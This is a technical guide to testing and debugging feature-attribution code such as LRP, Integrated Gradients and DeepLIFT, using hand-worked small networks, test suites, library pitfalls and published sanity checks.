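A failure is much easier to trace if it happens every time. It helps to put the model in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout, and to fix the seeds of all random number generators. Running the program twice on the same input then shows whether any randomness remains.

Comparing sampling methods between programs takes extra care. Koenen and Wright left out SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over sampled baselines, because two packages would agree only if they used the same seed and did the calculations in the same order. A user who can control the samples can generate them once and give them to both programs.

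Tests are worth running on both small random networks and the real model. Random networks run quickly and cover many combinations of layers. Koenen and Wright used 32 designs, with and without biases and with different activations and pooling layers, and drew 50 sets of random weights for each. Because the large discrepancies in the α-β rule appeared only in networks with biases, this variety also helped identify the cause. However, all these networks had a single hidden layer, so they couldn't reveal faults that occur only with two hidden layers or a skip connection. Testing the real model covers its depth, trained weights and unusual layers.

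### Tracing a failed conservation test

Start with the simplest settings: LRP-0 in every layer, no biases and an ε of zero, or a tiny one if the program needs it. Then work through these steps:

1. **Check the model's output.** Run the original model, then the version that the attribution program uses, then the original again. The outputs should match. If the last output differs from the first, the program has left altered weights or settings behind.
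2. **Check which output the program explains.** The relevance at the start of the backward pass should equal the chosen logit.
3. **Add up the relevance after every layer.** Going backward from the output, find the first layer where the total changes.
4. **Isolate that layer.** Save its inputs, its weights and the relevance that arrives from above, and run the rule on these alone.
5. **Compare it with a hand calculation.** One or two neurons are usually enough.
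6. **Restore the other settings one at a time.** Put back the biases, ε, γ and any special rules, and repeat the test after each change.

As an example, suppose that an LRP-0 program returns (0, 4) for the small network without biases at the input (1, 2). The scores sum to 4 instead of 5. The model's output is correct and the relevance starts at 5, so the next step is to add up each layer:

| Place | Correct relevance | Program's relevance | Program's total |
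|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hidden neurons | (6, −1) | (6, −1) | 5 |
| Features | (−1, 6) | (0, 4) | 4 |

The relevance disappears between the hidden neurons and the features. The first hidden neuron has contributions of 1 and 2 and a relevance of 6, so it should pass on 2 and 4. The program passes on 1.5 and 3. Both numbers are three quarters of the correct values, as if the program had divided by 4 instead of 3. The neuron's weighted sum was 4 with its original bias of 1, so the program must have saved a copy of the first layer's biases before the user set them to zero.

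When the biases are restored, the total should change from one layer to the next by the biases' share. Correct LRP-0 code gives 6.5 at the output, 6 at the hidden neurons and 5 at the features, so the biases' shares are 0.5 and 1.

In a network with skip connections, each total has to include every route that the relevance can take. If a block's output has a relevance of 10 and 7 of it goes through the skip connection, a total of 3 inside the block is correct.

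Layer totals can't locate the fault when a reduction test fails but the sum is correct. For LRP-0 on a ReLU network, the user can compare each neuron's relevance with its value times the output's derivative with respect to that neuron. In the example, the hidden neurons' products are 3·2 = 6 and 1·(−1) = −1. The fault is in the first layer with a mismatch, going backward from the output.

Captum has a version of LRP that returns the relevance at a chosen layer. According to Captum's FAQ, if a model uses the same module several times, layer attributions generally describe only the last use. LXT offers replacements for single layers, including a linear layer with the LRP-ε rule, so the user can compare results for an isolated layer. LXT's example starts with each output's own value as the relevance, which the user has to replace with the relevance saved from the failing run. The resulting relevance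 appears where PyTorch normally stores the gradient, but multiplying it by the input, as one might with a gradient, would be a mistake.

### A test suite for home-made LRP code

A programmer who writes LRP code can test each rule before combining the rules. The following suite is for a fully connected ReLU network with one output. `small` is the small network without biases.

```
LIMIT = 1e-10      # double precision, epsilon = 0

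scaled_gap(expected, scores) =
    |expected - sum(scores)| / max(|expected|, sum(|scores|))

mismatch(scores, reference) =
    max(|scores - reference|) / max(|reference|)

# Answers worked out by hand
require mismatch(LRP_0(small, (1, 2)), (-1, 6)) < LIMIT
require mismatch(LRP_gamma(small, (1, 2), 0.25),
                 (25/91, 430/91)) < LIMIT

for seed in 1 to 200:
    net = random network with biases, in double precision
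    x   = random input without negative values

    # Reduction test, with biases
    require mismatch(LRP_0(net, x), x * gradient(net, x)) < LIMIT

    # Conservation test, without biases
    bare = copy of net with every bias set to 0
    require bare(2 * x) = 2 * bare(x)
    if bare(x) > 0:
        for gamma in 0, 0.25, 1:
            scores = LRP_gamma(bare, x, gamma)
            require scaled_gap(bare(x), scores) < LIMIT

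# Real model, in evaluation mode
before = model(x_real)
scores = LRP(model, x_real)
require model(x_real) = before
require LRP(model, x_real) = scores
```

The random networks should have at least 20 neurons in each hidden layer, so that some are almost certain to be active. When a test fails, the programmer can recreate the network from its random seed. After these tests pass, the programmer can repeat the conservation test on a copy of the real model without biases.

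The programmer can check the suite by inserting errors on purpose and seeing whether a test fails. Software testers call this mutation testing, and *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* lists it among techniques that researchers have begun to adapt to machine learning. For example, leaving the bias out of the denominator should make only the reduction test fail, and replacing γ with γ² should make only the hand-worked case at γ = 0.25 fail.

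The suite takes the gradient as correct. That is usually safe with automatic differentiation, but a programmer who writes a custom backward pass should check it numerically. The usual method moves one feature up and down by a small amount δ:

derivative ≈ (f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)) / (2δ)

For the original small network at (1, 2), raising x1 to 1.01 gives an output of 6.49 and lowering it to 0.99 gives 6.51. The estimated slope is −0.02/0.02 = −1, which matches the gradient.

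In single precision, a δ of 0.000001 is too small. Neighboring representable values near an output of 6.5 are about 0.0000005 apart, so rounding alone can change the estimate by about a quarter. If δ is too large, the two points can fall on opposite sides of a ReLU's kink. For ReLU(x) at x = 0.001, a δ of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of 0.55 instead of 1. Double precision with a δ of about 0.00001 avoids most of these problems.

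Numerical checking doesn't work on a model with detached quantities. Detaching changes the gradient but not the output, and the numerical estimate uses only the output. For the neuron that squares its input of 3, the modified gradient is correctly 3, but the numerical estimate is 6. The programmer therefore has to run the check before detaching anything.

### Checks that compare two runs

Metamorphic testing can also help with attribution code. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls it and differential testing, which compares programs, the two most influential ways to test a program without known answers. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) explains that metamorphic testing is appealing because it is often easier to predict how two outputs relate than to predict either one.

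For attribution code, several of these relations take only a few lines to test:

| Change | What should happen | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Double the weights and bias that feed the chosen logit | Every score doubles | The program explains another class or a probability |
| Explain an input alone, then as part of a batch | The scores stay the same | The program mixes up examples, or batch normalisation is in training mode |
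| Add a feature whose weights are all zero | It scores zero and the other scores stay the same | The program assigns scores to the wrong features |
| Reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights | The scores stay the same | The program matches saved values to the wrong neurons |

On the small network without biases, the first change should turn (−1, 6) into (−2, 12). The third relation has exceptions, such as conditional Shapley values and some LRP rules for pixels.

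*Prioritization of Metamorphic Relations to reduce the cost of testing* (2022) cites earlier work in which tests like these found that two standard classifiers, k-nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, violated some of the expected relations. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that a violated relation doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. When that study compared the results with labelled data, metamorphic tests had missed a wrong original output in about 27% of test groups. In about 11%, they had found a problem even though the original output was correct.

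An exact answer is better when one is available. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses a model checker, a program that computes exact properties of a system, and compares a language model's claims with the checker's results. The paper's method runs the most informative tests first. For attribution code, a hand-worked network is a good first test because it is quick and shows which score is wrong.

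### Testing a library

It is best to test someone else's code through the same public functions that the real analysis will use, which also tests the user's settings. The test model should have a known answer and contain the same types of layers as the real model.

The next step is to check that every layer has a rule. The LRP source code on Captum's website assigns default rules by module type to linear layers, two-dimensional convolutions, several kinds of pooling, two-dimensional batch normalisation and a special addition module. It also accepts ReLU, tanh and dropout. For any other type, including GELU and LayerNorm, the program stops with an error unless the user has set a rule. Setting `verbose=True` prints the rules as the program applies them.

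This protection has gaps. The program checks only modules, so it misses a skip connection written as a plain `+`. It also accepts any propagation rule the user sets by hand, even one that doesn't suit the layer. SoftwareMill's *Source code for foxai.explainer.computer_vision.algorithm.lrp* sets a rule on every module in the model: LRP-γ for roughly the first half, LRP-0 for the last module and LRP-ε for those in between. In Captum, preset rules like these bypass the error for unsupported layers. The halfway point depends on the number of modules, including containers that do no calculation, so reorganising the code can change which rule a layer gets.

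Two other details of Captum's source code could easily mislead someone who is testing it:

- **Single layers.** The program searches for layers inside the model it receives. A linear layer on its own has nothing inside it, so it gets no rule, and the program returns the gradient times the output. For the output neuron of the small network without biases, this gives (10, −5) instead of (6, −1). Both sum to 5. Putting the layer inside a `Sequential` container avoids the problem.
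- **Repeated runs.** After each run, the program deletes the rules from all the layers, including any that the user set. The next run uses the default LRP-ε rule where one exists. On the small network without biases, a user who sets LRP-γ with γ = 1 should get about (1.14, 3.86) the first time and (−1, 6) the second. The user has to set the rules again before each run.

The documentation can be wrong too. The warning on Captum's *LRP* page that the scores sum to 1 is out of date, because the source code already multiplies them by the output. Multiplying again would make the scores for the small network without biases sum to 25 instead of 5. The page's explanation for a non-zero convergence delta includes ε but omits biases. For LRP, the delta is the output minus the sum of the scores, the reverse of Captum's convention for Integrated Gradients.

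Zennit replaces the gradients of PyTorch modules with LRP rules. According to its documentation, it works only on models built strictly from modules, including the activation functions. If the model calls an activation function directly rather than through a module, the ordinary gradient applies. Under the usual proportional rules, this doesn't affect the scores for ReLU, because active neurons have a slope of 1 and inactive ones have no relevance, but it changes them for GELU or sigmoid. Zennit's tool for merging batch normalisation in sequential models also requires the model to define its layers in the order it uses them. A user should therefore read the model's forward code as well as its list of modules.

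Passing a library's own tests doesn't guarantee correct scores. For example, one test in innsight's *test LRP* (2023) trains a small network on flower measurements, then checks that the LRP result has the right dimensions and number format. These checks are useful, but wrong scores with the right dimensions and format would pass them.

Saved scores for a few inputs, along with the version numbers of the library and PyTorch, are useful when rerunning the tests after an upgrade. If the scores change, the release notes may list a bug fix or a changed default that accounts for it, and the known-answer tests can show whether the new scores are right.

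### Comparing independent programs

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compares public programs with the researchers' own versions. The public programs were iNNvestigate for the gradient and LRP methods, the SHAP package for KernelSHAP and Expected Gradients, and a separate package for LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. Writing a second version forces the programmer to work through every detail of the definition, even if nobody uses that version later.

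The two programs must implement the same method, because different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey identify five choices that can differ: how a method treats absent features, its baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how it perturbs the input, and its conservation rule. Listing these choices for both programs can show why their results differ before anyone looks for a bug.

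Small differences in notation can also change the result. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, the formula for Gradient×Input puts absolute value signs around the gradient, but the text describes an ordinary product. On the small network, the formula gives (1, 6) and the ordinary product gives (−1, 6).

Packages can have different defaults even when their formulas match. Koenen and Wright had to adjust their settings for average pooling, because iNNvestigate and Captum always applied the plain LRP rule to those layers. Packages also use different stabilisers.

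The programs should also receive the same layers, because LRP and DeepLIFT scores can depend on how a model is written. Converting a model from one framework to another can merge or split layers, so a mismatch in scores may come from the conversion. Comparing the two models' outputs first will catch wrongly copied weights, but not merged or split layers.

Some packages, including innsight, iNNvestigate and deeplift, make their own copy of the model, while Captum and Zennit work on the original. If the package makes a copy, the user has to set the biases to zero first. Doing it afterward wouldn't change the small network's scores at the input (1, 2), because LRP-0 gives (−1, 6) with or without biases. At (1, 3.5), a copy that still has the biases would return scores that sum to 9.5 instead of 9.

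If two programs still disagree, the user can keep removing layers, neurons and inputs as long as the disagreement remains. Koenen and Wright reduced a disagreement with iNNvestigate to a network with a single weight. An example that small is also the most useful thing to include in a bug report.

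## Which faults pass both kinds of check?

A conservation test checks only the total, and a reduction test checks only one group of settings. A fault passes both if it leaves the total unchanged and has no effect at those settings. Several realistic faults do this, so users need additional tests.

### Wrong scores with the right total

On the small network without biases, a program that ignores the weights and divides the output of 5 equally returns (2.5, 2.5) instead of (−1, 6). Its conservation gap is zero on every input, although its scores use nothing from the model except the output. The conservation test gives only one equation for all the scores, even for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 features.

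Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose a program returns the plain gradient, (−1, 3), by mistake, and then multiplies both scores by 5/2 to bring the total to 5. The result, (−2.5, 7.5), passes, as would any other wrong scores rescaled this way, unless they originally summed to zero. Arras and colleagues note that some earlier LRP methods for transformers normalise relevance afterward to force the right total, instead of conserving it inside the attention layers. As with Shapley samplers, whose totals are right by construction, the test then shows nothing about the individual scores.

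A user can often detect rescaling by running the program on a case where correct code should leave a gap between the sum of the scores and the network's output. If a program's LRP-0 scores for the small network with its biases sum to 6.5 instead of 5, the program either spreads the biases' shares over the features or rescales the scores. Summing the relevance before the program's last step shows which it does.

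### Completeness for parts of an image

Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Local Completeness*, object to completeness as a measure of explanation quality for the same reason. Rescaling can give the right total even to a flat map, which has the same score for every pixel. They add that a good explanation doesn't need the right total, because methods such as Grad-CAM do well in many evaluations without guaranteeing it.

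Their measurements fit this view. One measure adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image, removes them from the full image, and compares how the class probability changes in each case. On the image network DenseNet201, Grad-CAM scored 44.9 and Integrated Gradients, which does guarantee the total of its attributions, scored 32.9.

They propose applying completeness to parts of the image. They cover random patches with black and record the model's response, which is the class probability for the covered image minus the probability for an all-black one. The scores of the visible pixels should sum to this response. In their example, the response for "great grey owl" is 0.8 for the full photograph and stays at 0.8 when they cover any of three areas. If no score is negative, all three areas must score zero, and the scores in the strip that is always visible must sum to 0.8.

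Usually no set of scores satisfies every such condition. The small network without biases shows why, with a baseline of (0, 0) in place of the black image:

| Visible features | Response | Sum for the equal split | Sum for LRP-0 | Sum for the best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| x2 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

SLOC, a method by Weiss Haddad and colleagues, looks for scores that make the squared gaps small on average, after dividing each by the number of visible pixels. Without the extra terms that favour smooth and sparse maps, it gives (−0.5, 4.5) here. The equal split does badly as soon as one feature is covered. But correct LRP-0 scores also miss by 2 when only x2 is visible, because covering x1 switches off the second hidden neuron. A gap on part of the input is therefore not evidence of a coding error in LRP.

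SLOC did well as an explanation method. On the measure above, its standard version scored 51.4 on DenseNet201, against 46.7 for the best other method, and 54.0 against 42.0 on a small vision transformer. These tests probably favor SLOC, because they cover and uncover parts of the image much as SLOC does when it fits its scores. Its lead was smaller on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds that tests whole body parts, where it scored 0.78 to 0.73 on one network and 0.88 to 0.87 on another. When the researchers compared heatmaps with hand-drawn object outlines, Deep Integrated Explanations overlapped better, scoring 0.66 to SLOC's 0.56.

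### When the reference has the same fault

A reduction test compares individual scores, so it catches the equal split and the rescaled gradient. However, the simpler method often runs on the same model object, input and class index, so a fault in any of these affects both sets of scores and the test can miss it.

For example, suppose an earlier run of Guided Backpropagation left its modified ReLUs in the model. On the small network without biases, the "gradient" is then (2, 2) instead of (−1, 3), and Gradient×Input returns (2, 4). An LRP-0 program that works through gradients also returns (2, 4), so the two agree. The conservation test catches the error because the scores sum to 6 instead of 5. Loading a fresh copy of the model for the reference avoids the false agreement.

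Neither test catches a fault in the input. Some libraries load images with the red and blue channels swapped. If the user's script swaps them and the model's normal pipeline doesn't, both methods correctly explain the swapped image, and the LRP scores sum to the model's logit for that image. The user can find the mistake by comparing this logit with the one from the normal pipeline.

Both kinds of check also miss faults in steps that run after the test. A script may take absolute values before drawing the heatmap, or attach scores to the wrong column names because an earlier step reordered the table. One way to check the labels is to set all the weights of one named feature to zero and see whether the zero score appears next to that name.

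### Six planted faults

The next table shows the results of deliberately putting six faults into LRP code. The conservation test and the comparison with Gradient×Input run on a copy without biases, and the comparison uses ε = 0 and γ = 0. The input is (1, 2), except in the last row.

| Fault | Faulty scores | Correct scores | Conservation | Comparison with Gradient×Input | A test that catches it |
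|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights transposed | (1.86, 3.14) | (−1, 6) | Passes | Fails | The comparison itself |
| Bias missing from the denominator | (−3.61, 10.11), with biases | (−1, 6) | Passes | Passes | The comparison on the unmodified model |
| ε subtracted instead of added | (−1.29, 6.49) at ε = 0.1 | (−0.78, 5.58) | Passes as ε approaches 0 | Passes | A hand-worked case at ε = 0.1 |
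| Wrong class explained | (4, 0) | (−1, 6) | Passes if the expected sum uses the same class | Passes if the reference uses the same class | A logit from a separate run |
| γ ignored | (−1, 6) at γ = 0.25 | (0.27, 4.73) | Passes | Passes | A hand-worked case at γ = 0.25 |
| GELU without its rule | 1.083 | 0.841 | Fails | Passes | The conservation test itself |

**Transposing the weights** of the hidden neurons changes them from (1, 1) and (3, −1) to (1, 3) and (1, −1). The program computes both the contributions and their sum from the wrong weights, so each neuron still passes on all its relevance, but in the wrong proportions. If the program took the sums from the model's forward pass instead, it would return (1, 14) and fail the conservation test. Transposing usually crashes the program when a layer has different numbers of inputs and outputs, so this fault goes unnoticed mainly in square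 layers.

**Missing bias.** On the unmodified network, the correct scores don't sum to the output because the biases have shares of it too. The faulty scores do, so a user who forgets the biases' shares would prefer the faulty program.

With the **wrong sign of ε**, the scores sum to 5.20 at ε = 0.1, while the correct scores sum to 4.80. Both sums differ from the conserved total by about the same amount, and as ε decreases, both gaps shrink at the same rate.

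A related fault is to add ε without giving it the sign of the weighted sum. In a plain ReLU network, this matters only when the logit is negative, because a hidden neuron with a negative sum is inactive and has no relevance. Tests that use only positive logits therefore miss the fault. If the user flips the signs of both output weights in the small network, the logit becomes −5. At ε = 0.1, the correct scores are then (0.78, −5.58), and the faulty ones are (0.81, −5.81).

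In the **wrong class** row, the network has a second output, h1 + h2, which equals 4. As with Captum's convergence delta, one wrong class index can change the scores, the expected sum and the reference together.

The last row, for GELU, uses a single neuron with an input of 1 and a weight of 1. The faulty program uses GELU's ordinary slope, as Gradient×Input does, so the fault makes their results match.

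### Hand-built models with known answers

A more general way to fill the gaps is to test on models whose workings are known. XAI-Units, a package by Lee and colleagues, pairs generated data with small networks whose weights were set by hand. Each network isolates one behaviour, as a unit test isolates one function. In one network, one feature changes the weight of another, and in a second, one feature cancels the effect of another. The package also includes image data and a language model trained to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle".

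Lee and colleagues ran several Captum methods on 1,000 examples from each tabular dataset and repeated this with five sets of models. These are some of the mean squared errors:

| Hand-built model | Gradient×Input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
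| A feature's zero value matters | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 |

The last row is the most interesting for checking code. According to Lee and colleagues, the cancelling feature drives the gradients in the hidden layer to zero, so both features score zero. A simple version is f(x, c) = ReLU(x − 5c), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of x = 2 and c = 1. The weighted sum is −3, so the neuron is off, and it stays off all the way from the baseline to the input. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all correctly return (0, 0).

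The benchmark's reference answer is instead (2, −2), because it adds x first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, and then c, which lowers it back to 0. Exact Shapley values average over both orders and give (1, −1). All three pairs sum to zero, and each is correct under its own definition. A mismatch with the reference answer on this model can therefore come from a difference in definitions, so the user has to work out what the method should return before blaming the code.

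The reference for the third model also has a weakness. The researchers designed this model to test whether a feature gets credit when its value of zero is meaningful. But the expected score is the change in output when the feature is set to zero, and that change is always zero if the feature is already zero. A program that gives such features no credit therefore gets full marks.

The cancelling features affected trained networks less. On networks trained for the same task, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish at once.

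The benchmark also showed a discrepancy in Captum's implementation of DeepLIFT. One of the benchmark's models is a linear layer followed by softmax, in which some features add the same amount to every class's logit. These features can't change the probabilities, so they should score zero. DeepLIFT gave them a mean squared score of 62.9 for the probabilities and 0.991 for the logits.

The DeepLIFT paper recommends explaining the logits in such cases and then normalising the contributions by subtracting each feature's average over all classes. If a feature adds 2 to every logit, its normalised contribution is 2 − 2 = 0. Lee and colleagues found that Captum did the reverse, normalising when explaining probabilities but not when explaining logits. With normalised logits, the error was 0.000. Those features do raise the logit, so the figure of 0.991 isn't a fault in itself, but the benchmark tests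 for something different.

### Features built to have no effect

Hand-built networks are small, but a user can also construct inputs with known properties for a large network. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) start with an image of random noise and add two patches. They adjust the pixels of the first patch until the network recognises a class A, and those of the second until it recognises a class B, while keeping the output for A the same with or without the second patch. The second patch is a null feature for class A, so an explanation of A should give it a score of zero.

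They made 1,000 such images and measured the scores in the null patch relative to the total the method assigned. Lower values are better.

| Method | Score of the null patch relative to the total |
|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation (finds a small region that preserves the prediction) | 0.047 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 |
| Gradient | 0.835 |
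| DeepSHAP (the method behind SHAP's DeepExplainer) | 1.03 |

Khakzar and colleagues argue that such experiments are necessary even for methods with proofs, because an implementation may not satisfy the proof's conditions. The DeepSHAP result is an example. Exact Shapley values give a null feature no credit, but DeepSHAP only approximates them.

A high value doesn't prove that the code is wrong, because the patches are only approximately null. Removing a patch that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7% on average. The definition of a null patch is also a problem, because the researchers test the patch only when it is fully present or fully absent, while Integrated Gradients passes through every state in between as well.

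The function f(x1, x2) = x1 + 6·x1·x2·(1 − x2) shows the difference. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the last term is always zero, so x2 has no effect. The Shapley values at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, are (1, 0). But on the straight line from the baseline, x2 takes values such as 0.5, where it does affect the output. Exact Integrated Gradients gives (2, −1), so correct code fails this null test. A better test uses a feature whose weights are exactly zero, because it has no effect anywhere on the line.

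### Randomising the weights

The best-known test of attribution methods changes the model instead of the input. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, explain that the heatmap should change because an explanation should depend on the parameters of the model it explains. Guided Backpropagation did badly because its heatmaps hardly changed when the last layers became random.

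*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) confirmed a bug in that experiment's own Guided Backpropagation code, which kept the heatmaps identical while the early layers were being randomised. Guided Backpropagation still failed in the paper's version of the test, as did several other methods, including Deconvnet, Excitation Backpropagation and LRP-α1β0. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT did not fail.

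The failures follow from the rules themselves. LRP-α1β0 never passes on a negative share, and repeated mixing with positive shares evens out any differences. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. The two columns show what happens to a relevance of 10 that starts at the first or the second neuron:

| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
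|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| 1 | (6, 4) | (4, 6) |
| 2 | (5.2, 4.8) | (4.8, 5.2) |
| 5 | (5.0016, 4.9984) | (4.9984, 5.0016) |

After five layers, where the relevance started hardly affects the result. Sixt and colleagues prove the general result that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which turns every starting vector into the same pattern, up to a scaling factor. Under LRP-0, the shares might instead be 150% and −50%. The two results after five layers are then (165, −155) and (−155, 165), so the difference grows. All of these pairs sum to 10.

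Real networks behave the same way. On the image classifier VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 produced almost the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". A user who looks only at rescaled heatmaps from this rule could explain the wrong class and never notice. Sixt and colleagues also removed the part of DeepLIFT that lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and DeepLIFT then had the same problem. They suggest that nobody noticed the problem earlier because most test images contain a single object and it is easy to blame the network for a strange explanation.

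### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on the weights, but reject the randomization test as a way to rank methods. The usual similarity measure is close to zero for unrelated heatmaps, so a program that returns fresh random noise each time gets an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

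They also argue that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely. If the lower layers filter out part of the image, the upper layers can't use it, whether or not their weights are random. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. When a neuron has inputs of 10 and 1 and both weights are random draws from the same zero-centred normal distribution, the larger input makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. In networks with skip connections, part of the signal bypasses the randomised layer.

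As evidence, Binder, Weber and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring parts of images with blurred copies and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat Gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test. They acknowledge that this measure also has problems, because the blurred images are partly implausible. They conclude that the randomisation test should be used only to establish whether or not the heatmap changes.

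The result also depends on how the researcher prepares the heatmaps. Binder, Weber and colleagues cite a reply by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, who found that the method passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores and fails if it uses absolute values.

Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. To reduce noise, one version averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input. The other randomises the whole model and measures whether the heatmap becomes more complex. The rankings changed considerably, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods in the second version. Every method they tested changed to some extent when the weights did, so all passed the yes-or-no test. Even the repaired tests were not very reliable. They scored from about 0.53 to 0.74 for reliability, where 1 is ideal, and random scores didn't always come last.

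On CLEVR-XAI, the most accurate method that Arras, Osman and Samek tested was LRP with the α1β0 rule in all hidden layers, although this is the rule that Sixt and colleagues criticise most. This method put 85% of its relevance on the object that the question was about, compared with 71% for Integrated Gradients and 49% for the gradient.

The two findings are compatible. In the example with two neurons, the final pattern doesn't depend on where the relevance starts, but it does depend on the shares in each layer. Those shares come from the neurons' values, which change with the question in the CLEVR network. LRP-α1β0 can therefore find the right object for each question even if it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question. Arras, Osman and Samek similarly argue that we should expect ordinary image classifiers to produce similar heatmaps for different classes, because they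 detect the same features for every class until the last layer.

### What the randomisation test can do for code

A correct program can fail the randomisation test, as LRP-α1β0 shows, and a faulty one can pass it. For example, if the small network's output weights of 2 and −1 are replaced with 1 and 1, as if these were new random values, the scores from the program with the planted transposed-weights fault change from (1.86, 3.14) to (−0.57, 4.57). This is a large change, and the first score reverses sign. The correct scores change from (−1, 6) to (4, 0). Both sets of scores change clearly, so the test can't be used to identify the correct program.

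Randomisation is still useful for finding one fault, which is a program that explains an outdated copy of the model. Such a program returns exactly the same scores, (−1, 6), after the weights change. The test should compare raw scores, because a rescaled heatmap from a correct LRP-α1β0 program may look the same before and after. A correct program's raw scores must change whenever the logit does, so on the small network their sum must fall from 5 to 4.
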